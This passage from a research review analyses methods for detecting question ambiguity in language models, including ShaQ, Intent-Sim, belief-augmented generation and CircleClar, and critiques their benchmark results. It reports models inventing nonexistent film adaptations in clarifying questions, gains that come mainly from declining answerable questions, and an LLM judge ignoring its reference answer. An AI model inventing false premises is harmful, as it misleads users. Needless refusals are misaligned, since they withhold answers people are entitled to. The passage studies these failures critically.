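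The encoder is also general-purpose, and Hoche and colleagues found that encoders of this kind rate contradictory sentences as similar. The main practical advantage of spectral uncertainty over clarification ensembling may be speed. With Phi-4, spectral uncertainty took 32 seconds per question, clarification ensembling 140 and semantic entropy 4. Spectral uncertainty used an average of 57 answers per question, but the extra samples do not explain its better score, because semantic entropy reached only 0.550 with 57 answers.

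### Finding the unclear part of the question

An estimate of ambiguity for the whole question does not indicate what to ask the user. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, divide the estimate among the parts of the question. In their method, ShaQ, a language model marks the phrases that could have more than one meaning and writes three possible meanings for each. The model under test answers the question five times under every combination of meanings, so two phrases require 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 answers and three phrases require 135.

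ShaQ divides a question's ambiguity among its unclear parts using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint result among contributors. In the question "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", both the city and whether an antenna counts towards the height are unclear. Suppose that naming the city lowers the entropy by 0.5 nats, settling the antenna lowers it by 0.1, and doing both lowers it by 0.8. Naming the city then lowers the entropy by 0.5 if done first and by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if done second, so its share is the average, 0.6. Settling the antenna lowers it by 0.1 or 0.3, so its share is 0.2. The shares add up to the full 0.8, and the system should ask about the city because its share is larger.

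A simpler method measures only what each phrase contributes after the other is clear. That gives 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to more than the total. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this method was close to chance at detecting ambiguity.

The table shows how well the three methods separated ambiguous from clear AmbigQA questions. The Phi-4, Llama and Qwen results are from Walha and colleagues, and the others are from Lee and colleagues.

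| Answering model | Clarification ensembling | Spectral uncertainty | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.635 | 0.692 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.595 | 0.604 | – |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.614 | 0.623 | – |
| Qwen-3 30B | 0.563 | 0.599 | – |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.653 | 0.648 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.607 | – | 0.658 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.646 | – | 0.636 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.634 | – | 0.642 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | – | 0.648 |

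Clarification ensembling never came close to its original 0.717, although most of these models are newer than GPT-3.5. The most likely reason is a difference in how the clarified versions were produced. In the original test, Hou and colleagues showed GPT-4 the 16 most similar questions as examples for each question. Lee and colleagues used three fixed examples, and Walha and colleagues used only written instructions. If so, the method works best where someone has already annotated many similar questions.

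ShaQ did much better on AmbiEnt, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On 150 pairs with GPT-5.4 mini, its AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.554 for clarification ensembling. Ambiguity in AmbiEnt comes mostly from wording, so a model can find it without knowing obscure facts.

Neither dataset marks which words are ambiguous, so these scores do not test whether ShaQ picks the right phrase. Lee and colleagues tested this indirectly by having a language model play a user who rewrites an ambiguous question after seeing the uncertainty scores. With ShaQ's scores, the rewrites changed 5.5 words on average and lowered the entropy from about 0.375 to 0.337, compared with 6.5 words and a final entropy of 0.342 with semantic entropy. The difference in entropy between the two methods is tiny, and lower entropy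 does not show that a rewrite kept the user's meaning.

ShaQ also chooses the meanings of each phrase independently, which can produce odd combinations. For example, one reading of "The man in the suit walked into the bank" could have a bank robber walking into a riverbank.

### Simulating the user's reply

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduces Intent-Sim, which estimates how spread out the possible readings of a question are. The model writes one clarifying question, then plays the user and samples ten replies to it, rather than sampling answers to the original question. An implication model merges replies that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the resulting groups is the score.

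For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. The simulated user meant awards won in 80% of replies and nominations in 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.500 nats. The rule for grouping replies is looser than the one for semantic entropy, because one reply only has to imply the other. A vague reply that follows from two specific ones will therefore put both in the same group.

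A high Intent-Sim score means that the user's intent is unclear, but the score doesn't measure whether the model could answer once the user explains.

Zhang and Choi tested the method on AmbigQA, AmbiEnt and the translation of ambiguous English sentences into French. One such sentence was "There, on the trunk", where "trunk" could mean a car's trunk or a storage chest. They used GPT-3 and two Llama 2 chat models, in six combinations of model and task. Each method ranked the inputs, and the top 10%, 20% or 30% received a clarifying question and the user's answer. GPT-3.5 wrote these exchanges from the annotated readings, so the test measured only how well each method selected inputs for clarification.

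Clarifying every input produces some total gain in accuracy, and clarifying a random 10% of inputs should produce about 10% of that gain. The table gives the percentage of the total gain that each method achieved, averaged over the six combinations.

| Method | Asking on 10% | Asking on 20% | Asking on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Answer likelihood | 7.0 | 15.7 | 21.7 |
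| Semantic entropy | 12.7 | 21.2 | 31.5 |
| Intent-Sim | 14.2 | 22.2 | 30.5 |

Intent-Sim was the best of these at 10%, but at 30% it was no better than choosing at random. At 10%, it doubled the gain of random selection for only one combination, Llama 2 7B on AmbiEnt, where it achieved 24% of the total gain. The 2023 abstract presents the doubling as a general result, but Zhang and Choi (2025) left that claim out of the published abstract.

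The possible gain from clarification was also small. The figures for GPT-3 on AmbigQA imply that clarifying every question would have raised accuracy by about 4.7 percentage points. Clarifying the 10% of questions that Intent-Sim ranked highest raised it by about 0.8 points, the same as with semantic entropy, compared with about 0.5 for a random 10%. Across the six combinations, Intent-Sim predicted which inputs would benefit from clarification with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.63. Zhang and Choi partly blame the small number of samples, because ten replies give many inputs the same score.

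Unlike most other tests, Zhang and Choi's accounts for some readings being more likely than others. It treats the answer originally annotated for each Google question as a sample of what the user meant. Measured this way, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 51.8% to 61.8%. With every reading weighted equally, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%, so counting rare readings as much as common ones made the gain from clarification almost twice as large.

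### Showing the model an earlier answer

Yadkori and colleagues proposed a different test in 2024. The software asks the question, adds the model's answer to the prompt and asks again. If the first answer changes what the model says next, the model probably lacks the fact and is relying on the prompt. If it doesn't, the answers probably vary because the question has more than one good answer.

The score is the mutual information between the two answers. Suppose a model gives each of two names half the time. If the second answer does not depend on the first, each of the four pairs of names has a probability of 0.25 and the score is 0. If the model always repeats the name in the prompt, the score is 0.693 nats. If it repeats the name 90% of the time, the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

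As Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out, the method assumes that ambiguity does not make the model sensitive to an earlier answer. That seems doubtful when a question has two readings. If the prompt already contains "Merry Clayton", a model that can name both singers could reasonably repeat her name because the prompt suggests that the question is about the recording. The method would treat this as missing knowledge.

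Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the score with Llama 3.1 8B. It predicted whether an AmbigQA question was ambiguous with an AUROC of 0.54, the same as semantic entropy. A pure measure of missing knowledge need not predict ambiguity, but it should be good at predicting errors on clear questions. The score, which they call "prompted change" in their error-prediction tests, did much worse at this than semantic entropy on TriviaQA. These results come from another group's implementation, so the original might do better.

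### Asking a second model for a diagnosis

Full answers often contain clues that a count of names would miss. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen, and some answers added that Borden served until July and Meighen took office that month. These details show that the model has the facts and that the question is ambiguous because both men held office in 1920.

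*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to identify why a model's answers disagree. The method samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions whose answers vary by more than a set amount. OpenAI's o1-mini then receives each remaining question with its ten answers, which the prompt attributes to a fictional person called Tom. It labels the cause of the disagreement as an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. If knowledge is missing, it also names the missing fact or concept.

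To check the labels, Nan and colleagues clarified each question, sampled ten new answers and measured how much the entropy fell. Entropy should fall most for questions where ambiguity caused the uncertainty.

| Dataset and answering model | Ambiguous question | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
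| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is as expected in all four rows, so the labels contain some information. But the entropy also fell by a quarter to a half in the cases o1-mini had labelled as missing knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that clarification has little effect in those cases. Some of the fall would probably have happened without clarification, because the questions were chosen for having one set of ten answers that varied a lot. This favours sets that were unusually varied by chance, and a second set will tend to vary less.

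Nan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established the true cause for these questions, so they cannot measure how often the labels are right. The labels may overstate ambiguity. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that language models asked for the source of uncertainty tended to call the question ambiguous and seldom attributed it to their own lack of ability. A system with that bias would ask the user for clarification when it should abstain.

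The second half of the method has more direct support. When the answers to a physics or chemistry question varied, the software searched the web for the missing concept and added a short passage to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. The diagnosis can therefore be useful even if the software doesn't ask the user anything, at least if the model can apply what the search finds. In a manual check of 40 questions, 23 answers were still wrong after the search, mostly because of faulty logic or arithmetic.

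### Missing and invented readings

Clarification ensembling, spectral uncertainty and ShaQ work only if a language model can write out the question's actual interpretations, which is often difficult on AmbigQA. A model that lacks information about the Stones' touring singers is unlikely to write a version of the question about the tour. Intent-Sim has a similar weakness because it relies on a single clarifying question. If that question is about the wrong detail, the simulated replies cannot reveal the right one.

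Most of the experiments avoided part of this problem by using one model to answer and a stronger one to write or diagnose. They paired GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, Phi-4 with GPT-4o, and Llama 3 8B with o1-mini. In practice, anyone with access to the stronger model would probably use it to answer as well. When Nan and colleagues had Llama 3 8B diagnose its own answers, the gap between the ambiguity and knowledge labels shrank from 12.8 to 6.4 percentage points on AmbigQA but grew on OpenBookQA.

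The opposite error is to invent interpretations of a clear question. Walha and colleagues prompted the model for as many different clarifications as possible, but let it reply that none was needed. If the model invents a distinction and then guesses a different answer for each version of the question, the differences between its guesses look like the result of ambiguity.

Guessing can inflate the ambiguity estimate even if every version of a question means the same thing. Suppose a model guesses evenly among six singers when given three rewordings of one clear question. The true ambiguity is zero, but with ten answers per version the estimate averages about 0.21 nats, because the guesses rarely split the same way for each version. With five answers per version, the number that Lee and colleagues used, it averages about 0.41. For comparison, the average estimate in the 2023 AmbigQA test was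 0.28 nats for clear questions and 0.67 for ambiguous ones. The more widely a model guesses, the more ambiguous the question seems, which is the confusion these methods are supposed to remove. More answers per version would reduce the error but require more computation.

### Ambiguous for whom?

Hou et al., Walha et al. and Lee et al. all scored their estimates of ambiguity against human labels, which are the same for every model. A system also needs to know whether its model can answer more than one of the readings, and the model-specific labels of Tang et al. record this. If a model has to guess the answer to the tour version of the Gimme Shelter question, a high ambiguity score still counts as a success because annotators marked the question as ambiguous, but a clarifying question would not help a user who meant the tour.

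The estimate of missing knowledge should help here, since it is high when the model guesses the answer to one version of the question. However, Hou et al. and Walha et al. tested their methods on detecting ambiguity and on predicting errors as separate tasks, often with different datasets. A system that has to choose between answering, asking for clarification and abstaining needs both estimates for the same question and a rule for combining them.

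## Simulated dialogues in which the model reads its own samples

In belief-augmented generation (BAG), which Baan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, software puts ten sampled answers into a new prompt for the model that produced them. The model reads the samples, decides whether to answer, ask for clarification or abstain, and writes the reply. Clarification ensembling and similar methods instead turn the samples into numbers and use a separate rule to choose the reply. The name BAG comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software adds documents from an outside source to the prompt. BAG needs no training and no access to token probabilities, so it also works with closed models.

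Baan and colleagues tested BAG in short conversations with a simulated user. Accuracy on answered questions rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points with the best of three prompts for each model. For most of the models, nearly all of that gain probably came from declining questions rather than clarifying them.

### From ten samples to a final answer

A conversation has at most four turns:

1. The user asks a question.
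2. The software samples ten answers, which the user never sees, and adds them to a prompt with the question and instructions for choosing a reply. The model names its choice, gives a short reason and writes a response. The user sees only the response. An answer or a refusal ends the conversation.
3. If the model asked a clarifying question, the simulated user replies.
4. The model gives its final reply.

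In the extended version, BAG+, the software samples ten new answers before the fourth turn, this time based on the whole conversation so far. The model reads them and either answers or declines, since it can't ask a second question.

Suppose the model has asked which version of "Gimme Shelter" the user means, and the simulated user, whose hidden intent is the tour, replies "the live shows". If nine of the ten new samples are "Lisa Fischer", the model gives that answer. If the samples include five different singers, it declines to answer. With only one round of BAG, the model would have no second set of samples in which to see this disagreement, and would probably give one of the five names.

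Because the samples are full sentences, BAG could catch a hidden reading of the question that a count of names would miss. Ten answers may all name Clayton, but if several include "on the 1969 recording", the model could detect that the user never mentioned the recording. But the instructions don't encourage this, because they make agreement among the samples a reason to answer.

### Three sets of instructions

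The prompts turn earlier computational methods into written instructions. If the samples contradict one another, the model should treat this as a sign that it may lack the fact, which is the idea behind semantic entropy. If the samples interpret the question differently, the model should ask the user to clarify. If they agree, it should give an answer that represents the whole set. This last idea comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the sample most similar on average to the others.

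Baan and colleagues wrote three versions:

- With BAG1, the model treats the samples as its state of knowledge. It answers if they are consistent, clarifies if that would resolve an ambiguity, and abstains if the question is clear but the samples contradict one another too much.
- With BAG2, the model writes an answer that represents the whole set if the samples agree. It may abstain only if the samples are contradictory and no useful clarifying question exists.
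- With BAG3, the model first groups the samples by meaning and then writes, for each group, a reading of the question that would lead to that answer. It clarifies if there are two or three groups with different, coherent readings. It abstains if there are too many groups or if it can't find readings for them.

The differences matter most when a model is guessing. If a weak model receives the clear question about the recording and names Clayton seven times and Fischer three times, BAG1 gives it a direct reason to abstain. With BAG2, it first has to consider whether a clarifying question could help. With BAG3, it has to explain why someone might answer "Fischer", and it can easily cite the tour, even though the user has already ruled that out.

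### What BAG was compared with

The test used 1,832 AmbigQA questions and six models: OLMo2-7B, OLMo2-13B, OLMo3-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Baan and colleagues turned off the models' thinking mode because it used too many tokens, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before replying.

Each question came with one reading that the user was supposed to have in mind. An answer counted as correct only if it fitted that reading. The researchers compared BAG with three other ways of answering.

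The ordinary baseline receives only the question. The disambiguation oracle receives the annotators' clarified version of it, for example with "on tour" added, and otherwise works like the baseline. It shows what a model could achieve if it always learned what the user meant without asking. Strategy-augmented generation (SAG) lets the model choose among the same three replies, with similar instructions but no samples. In SAG+, the model may also decline after the user replies to a clarifying question. Comparing BAG+ with SAG+ therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of the samples.

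The table gives accuracy in percent, leaving out the questions that a system declined.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Oracle | SAG+ | BAG, best prompt | BAG+, best prompt | BAG+, worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 44.7 | 41.7 |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 54.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 52.9 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 40.8 |
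| Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 60.6 | 63.8 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 68.4 |

With the best prompt for each model, one round of BAG raised accuracy over the ordinary baseline by 12.4 points on average, and two rounds raised it by 18.5. The two-round gains ranged from 10.3 points for OLMo2-13B to 28.2 for OLMo3-7B. After two rounds, all 18 combinations of model and prompt did better than both the ordinary baseline and SAG+.

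These averages somewhat overstate the gains, because each model's best prompt was chosen using the same questions that measure the gain. Averaged over all three prompts, the gains are 6.7 points after one round and 14.3 after two. After two rounds, the best prompt was BAG1 for OLMo2-7B and both Qwen3 models, BAG2 for OLMo2-13B and Gemini, and BAG3 for OLMo3-7B.

For some models, the wording of the instructions mattered more than whether the model saw samples. After one round, Qwen3-8B scored 58.8% with BAG1 but only 32.6% with BAG3, slightly below the score for its ordinary answers. Baan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the design of BAG3, which leads to more clarifying questions, and partly to how well each model follows instructions. Gemini follows instructions best, and its results varied least with the wording.

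### More accuracy without more correct answers

BAG+ beat the oracle in 17 of the 18 combinations. That is suspicious, because the oracle already has the reading that a clarifying question is supposed to reveal. The likely explanation is that Baan and colleagues leave the questions BAG declines out of its accuracy, while the baseline and the oracle answer nearly every question.

The effect can be large. Qwen3-14B's ordinary answers were right on 40.1% of 1,832 questions, or about 735, and wrong on the other 1,097. If a system withheld 680 of the wrong answers and kept the rest, 735 of the remaining 1,152 would be right. Its accuracy would then be 63.8%, the same as the BAG+ figure, with no new correct answers.

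No real system picks out wrong answers that cleanly. Suppose the model also declined a fifth of the questions it would have answered correctly. It could reach 63.8% accuracy on the questions it answered by giving 588 right answers and 334 wrong ones, but its coverage would be only 50%. Users would get 147 fewer right answers than from the ordinary model, and 763 fewer wrong ones. That is better for users if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one (147 / 763 = 0.19). For most purposes it probably is, so declining can be an improvement, though a different one from working out what the user meant.

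A rise in accuracy means only that models would have been right less often on the declined questions than on the rest, though Baan and colleagues write that it means models abstain on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. In their results, ordinary answers were sometimes right on the questions that BAG declined, so some refusals deprived the user of a correct answer.

Coverage figures would show how much of the gain comes from refusals. The paper charts how often each model chose each reply, but has no table that puts coverage next to accuracy. Baan and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can rerun the experiment and measure coverage.

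#### A rough limit on coverage

The oracle's score gives a rough idea of the missing figure. Qwen3-8B answered 33.7% of the questions correctly when it received the clarified versions. If BAG+ gave no more correct answers than that, an accuracy of 60.2% is possible only if it answered at most 33.7 / 60.2 = 56% of the questions. The same calculation for the best prompt of each model gives these limits:

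| Model | Oracle accuracy | BAG+ accuracy | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 36.3% | 44.7% | 81% |
| OLMo2-13B | 49.6% | 55.6% | 89% |
| OLMo3-7B | 25.2% | 52.9% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 60.2% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.8% | 63.8% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.7% | 69.8% | 98% |

These limits are not strict. A model that reads ten samples can follow the majority and recover a fact that a single answer would have missed, and the simulated user may give helpful hints. But voting and hints would have to be remarkably effective to explain a rise from 25.2% to 52.9%, so OLMo3-7B almost certainly declined a large share of the questions.

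A fairer test would compare systems at the same coverage. For instance, the software could compute the semantic entropy of the same ten samples, decline the highest-entropy questions until it had declined as many as BAG+ did, and answer the rest in the ordinary way. If BAG+ still did better, reading the samples would have provided a benefit that counting them does not. The published results do not include this comparison.

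### How much clarification could have helped

The oracle also shows that most of these models had little to gain from clarification. Knowing the user's reading raised accuracy by 0.5 points for OLMo3-7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B, 2.4 for OLMo2-7B, 2.7 for Qwen3-14B and 4.3 for OLMo2-13B. Only Gemini gained much more, at 9.6 points. The average gain was 3.4 points, compared with 18.5 for BAG+ with the best prompts.

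Baan and colleagues also conclude from the oracle that a clarified question does not help a model that lacks the fact. Their chart dividing the gain among answering, clarifying and abstaining is consistent with this. Most of the gain came from abstaining for the Qwen3 models, while the three replies contributed more evenly for Gemini.

Models also sometimes received a question that spelled out one reading and correctly answered a different one. When Baan and colleagues accepted an answer to any annotated reading, these cases raised the oracle's accuracy by 4.7 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. The researchers suspect that models favor the most prominent reading so strongly that a few extra words don't change the answer, perhaps because the models lack facts that fit the other readings.

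OLMo3-7B is the clearest example of a gain that has little to do with clarification. With BAG3, it scored 26.7% after one round and 52.9% after two. In the second round, which follows the user's reply, the model is sampled again and may decline to answer. The new samples' semantic entropy was only 1.7% lower than the old samples', on average across the three prompts, whereas informative replies should have made the samples agree much more. The model was still guessing after the clarification, so the second round probably helped mainly by allowing it to decline.

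Entropy fell by 54% for Gemini and by 14% to 20% for the other four models. This ranking roughly follows the oracle results, which makes it more believable, but the percentages probably overstate the effect of the user's reply. BAG asks about questions whose samples happened to vary, so some of the fall would probably have happened without the reply, as in the tests of diagnoses by a second model. Drawing a second set of samples for the unchanged question would have shown how much to subtract.

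The samples may not have been necessary for Gemini, since most of its gain came from offering it the three replies. SAG+ raised its accuracy from 59.1% to 67.4%, and BAG+ reached 68.4% to 69.8%. With about 1,800 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the extra 1.0 to 2.4 points are weak evidence that the samples helped. Gemini was the strongest model in the test, and current models know much more than it did.

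### Do the choices follow the samples?

Baan and colleagues also tested whether BAG is faithful to the model's distribution, meaning that it answers when the samples agree and asks for clarification or abstains when they differ. They had Gemini group each set of ten samples by main answer, then computed each set's semantic entropy. The sets ranged from a single answer to ten different ones. For the smaller models, every level of variety in between was about equally common, whereas about half of Gemini's own sets contained a single answer.

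With BAG, four of the six models answered directly when entropy was low, and asked for clarification or abstained more often as it rose. The exceptions were the two OLMo2 models, which are the oldest and follow instructions less well. With SAG, the models' choices did not track entropy.

The SAG result is more interesting because it suggests that a model given only the question and the three options does not base its choice on how much its own answers would vary. This is consistent with the finding by Kirchhof and colleagues that models describe their distributions poorly without seeing samples. The BAG result is close to a check that the models can follow instructions, since the prompt contains the ten samples and tells the model to let their agreement guide its choice. It also treats both clarifying and abstaining as responses to high entropy, so it cannot show whether a model chose correctly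 between them.

There is better evidence that BAG picks out the hard questions. Baan and colleagues compared the accuracy of the models' ordinary answers on the questions that BAG later answered directly, clarified or declined. Accuracy was sometimes two to three times as high on the questions BAG answered as on those it declined, with the clarified questions in between. For every model except OLMo2-7B, BAG separated easy questions from hard ones better than SAG did. This comparison avoids the coverage problem because it uses the same set of ordinary answers throughout.

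The samples therefore helped the model decide when to decline. They seem to have been less useful, and perhaps harmful, for deciding when to ask for clarification. With Qwen3-14B, 69.0% of the questions on which SAG asked for clarification were ambiguous, compared with an average of 61.3% across BAG's three prompts. With Gemini, the figures were 76.7% and 63.9%.

Those BAG figures are not far above chance. Baan and colleagues report that 58.5% of the questions are ambiguous, but this seems to include the 170 questions they removed. Without them, the share is (0.585 × 2,002 − 170) / 1,832, or about 55%.

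SAG may have an advantage here because it clarified fewer questions and kept to the more obvious cases. The percentages don't show how many ambiguous questions each method missed. But samples could also make the choice worse, because a model that sees four different names has an extra reason to think the question has four readings, even if it is only guessing. A model that sees only the question can base its decision on the wording.

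### Ambiguity that does not exist

Baan and colleagues read many of the dialogues and found that the clarifying questions were generally useful when the samples stated their context. If some samples begin "In the US" and others "In Canada", the model can ask which country the user means. If some name the FIFA World Cup and others the Rugby World Cup, it can ask which tournament the user means.

When the samples lack such context, models sometimes invent it. If a model does not know who played a character in a film, its samples may name several actors. In some dialogues, the model attributed the different names to several nonexistent adaptations, each with a different cast, and asked the user which one they meant.

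This is the same confusion of guessing with ambiguity that affects clarification ensembling, but here it leads the model to ask the user a question. BAG3 makes the confusion more likely because it requires the model to propose an interpretation for every group of answers. Baan and colleagues note that models can almost always think of one, and that this is why they ask so often with that prompt.

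They defend such questions as honest reflections of what the model finds plausible, and as arguably better than giving one of the wrong answers. That seems too generous, because users can check a wrong name but are less likely to check a false claim contained in a question, such as one about a film that does not exist. The user may pick one of the invented versions at random, and the model will then answer as if the matter were settled. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people read recommendations less carefully after an assistant had asked them questions. If they treat factual answers the same way, an invented ambiguity followed by a guess could do more harm than the guess alone.

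In BAG+, the second sample set offers some protection. If the model is still guessing after the user's reply, the new samples should disagree and the model can decline to answer. The protection fails if the invented detail leads the model to give the same name in all ten samples, because it then appears to know the answer.

### Cost and the length of the samples

BAG samples ten answers, which the model must then read before writing its reply. Ordinary answers from Qwen3-14B averaged 99 words, so the model writes about 1,000 words before starting its reply. BAG+ needs twice as many samples for a clarified question.

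Baan and colleagues compare this with thinking mode, which made Qwen3 write seven times as many tokens as an ordinary answer for only two more points of accuracy. They point out that ten samples don't use many more tokens than that, and that software can draw them in parallel, so the user waits less, though the total cost is still higher. The two-point gain is hard to compare with BAG's gains, which are calculated without the declined questions.

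Shorter samples would require less computation. Baan and colleagues repeated the experiments with samples of at most one sentence, which reduced the average length for Qwen3-14B from 99 words to 15. They also tried asking for a concise answer. The table shows the accuracy of BAG+ with the best prompt in each case. The SAG+ column is the same for every sample length because SAG+ does not use samples.

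| Model | Full-length samples | Concise samples | One-sentence samples | SAG+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 44.7 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 41.5 |
| OLMo2-13B | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 46.8 |
| OLMo3-7B | 52.9 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 49.7 | 46.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.8 | 60.4 | 54.9 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.8 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 67.4 |

The three OLMo models lost little or nothing with short samples, and OLMo2-7B improved, possibly because it is poor at analysing ten long answers at once. The Qwen3 models lost much of their gain. Without coverage figures, it is hard to tell whether they became worse at choosing which questions to decline or declined fewer of them.

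Gemini, the strongest model, scored 3.5 points lower with concise sampled answers than with no samples. These answers averaged only six words, so most were probably bare names or dates. One-sentence samples, which were about twice as long, brought it nearly level with SAG+. Any benefit Gemini got from its samples seems to have come from the text around the answers, which most sampling methods discard, and not from the spread of the answers alone.

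### How far to trust the simulated user

Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the user. For an ambiguous question, its prompt contained the annotators' clarified version as the user's secret intent. For a clear question, which has no clarified version, the prompt contained the correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it. If a clarifying question was off topic or impossible to answer, the simulated user was supposed to reply "I don't know", so that poor questions would not yield useful information.

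Baan and colleagues checked how often the simulated user gave away the correct answer. It appeared in 1.7% of the user's replies, but in many of those cases the model's clarifying question had already mentioned it. Excluding those cases leaves 0.7%. Such leaks occurred in only 1.9% of the dialogues where clarification turned a wrong answer into a right one, so they can't explain much of the gain.

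This check catches replies that contain the answer but misses hints. Hints are a particular worry when the original question was already clear. Clear questions made up 38.7% of those on which Qwen3-14B asked for clarification with BAG, and 36.1% of those on which Gemini asked for it. In all of these dialogues, the simulated user knew the answer. If the model asks which of two film versions the user means, a simulated user who knows the actor's name can pick the version that fits it. Real users could not do this, because they are asking for the name. The effect may be small, but it favours any method that asks unnecessary questions.

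In other respects, the simulated user was less helpful than a person would be. About 5% of its replies were just "I don't know". In one dialogue, the question was what the dog in *Midsomer Murders* is called, and the secret intent was the dog's breed. The model explained that the series had featured several dogs and asked which of two detectives the user meant. The simulated user replied "I don't know", on the grounds that the detective had nothing to do with the breed. Baan and colleagues point out that a real user might have said they wanted the breed.

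That dialogue also shows that some of the hidden intents are odd. Few people who ask what a dog is called want to know its breed, and the model's question was sensible. A test with real users would probably contain fewer such intents, but it would also include vague and mistaken replies, which this simulated user was not designed to give, unlike the simulated users in ClarifyMT-Bench.

### The judge and the reference answers

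Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether each answer was correct, by comparing it with the annotated one. Baan and colleagues used a model as judge because string matching had produced many false positives and false negatives. They checked 30 verdicts by hand and found one mistake, an accuracy of 97%. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 83% to nearly 100%. All 30 were ordinary answers from OLMo2-13B, so the check is weak evidence of how well the judge handles answers at the end of a BAG dialogue.

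The one mistake concerned the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?". The model replied that the two characters have no names, which is true of the boy in the book, but the annotated reading was about who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The judge accepted the reply based on its own knowledge, despite instructions to treat the annotated answer as authoritative. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) covers failures of this kind, in which a judge's knowledge interferes with its use of the reference answer.

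The judge's instructions also put ordinary answers at a disadvantage. The judge must mark an answer wrong if it mentions the correct name only incidentally, for example as one item in a list. A reply that gives Clayton for the recording and Fischer for the tour would answer either user's question, but the judge could mark it wrong for both. If the judge rejected many ordinary replies that gave several answers, the baseline scores are too low, which overstates the gains from BAG.

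Some of the reference answers are outdated. One question asks when the current queen of England took the throne, and the expected answer is still 6 February 1952. Baan and colleagues used a classifier to remove time-sensitive questions, which discarded about 30% of the set. Accuracy rose by a few points for every method, but the differences between methods stayed about the same, so outdated answers are unlikely to explain BAG's advantage.

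Errors in the ambiguity labels matter more for judging when BAG should clarify. Tang and colleagues checked AmbigQA by hand to build a cleaner set of 100 questions and found several kinds of error. Annotators had marked "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous because it has two parts. They had also treated a question about the first person to land a quadruple jump in figure skating as ambiguous by adding a version about the first woman. Other questions were ambiguous but were missing a plausible reading, or had several clarified versions with the same answer.

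A model is right to answer the skating question directly, but under the labels this counts as missing an ambiguity. The labels may therefore explain some of the apparent weakness of BAG's clarifying questions, but they can't explain all of it. SAG did better on the same labels, and Tang and colleagues, who based their labels on the answers each model could give, found BAG close to always choosing the same reply in most settings.

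## Checking the choice against the answers a model can actually give

BAG uses only the readings that turn up in its ten samples. It can't ask about a reading that the model could produce but that none of the samples followed, and it sometimes asks about one that the model made up to explain its guesses. Tang and colleagues addressed both problems with CircleClar, published in October 2026, five months after BAG. CircleClar has the model list possible answers, then tests which of them the model can reproduce from a clarified question. In their tests, CircleClar made the three-way choice better than BAG, which mostly did little better than making the same choice for every question. How far this result counts against BAG depends on how they defined the right choice.

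### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

Tang and colleagues separate the ambiguity of a question itself (world ambiguity) from its ambiguity for a particular model. For example, "Who directed *The Jungle Book*?" has at least three correct answers because several films share the title. Wolfgang Reitherman directed the 1967 cartoon, Stephen Sommers the 1994 film and Jon Favreau the 2016 remake. The question therefore has world ambiguity, whichever model receives it.

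Model ambiguity depends on how many of those answers a particular model can give. When the user specifies the year, one model may reliably name Reitherman and Favreau, a second only Reitherman, and a third none of the directors. The question is ambiguous only for the first model, which should ask for clarification. The second should answer "Reitherman" and the third should abstain.

### Counting answers instead of readings

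Readings are awkward to count, because a model can phrase the same one in many ways. Tang and colleagues get around this with three requirements for a clarification, by which they mean a rewritten question that settles on one reading:

- Uniqueness: the clarification has exactly one answer.
- Faithfulness: that answer is also a valid answer to the original question.
- Answer equivalence: two clarifications belong to the same class if they have the same answer, and only then.

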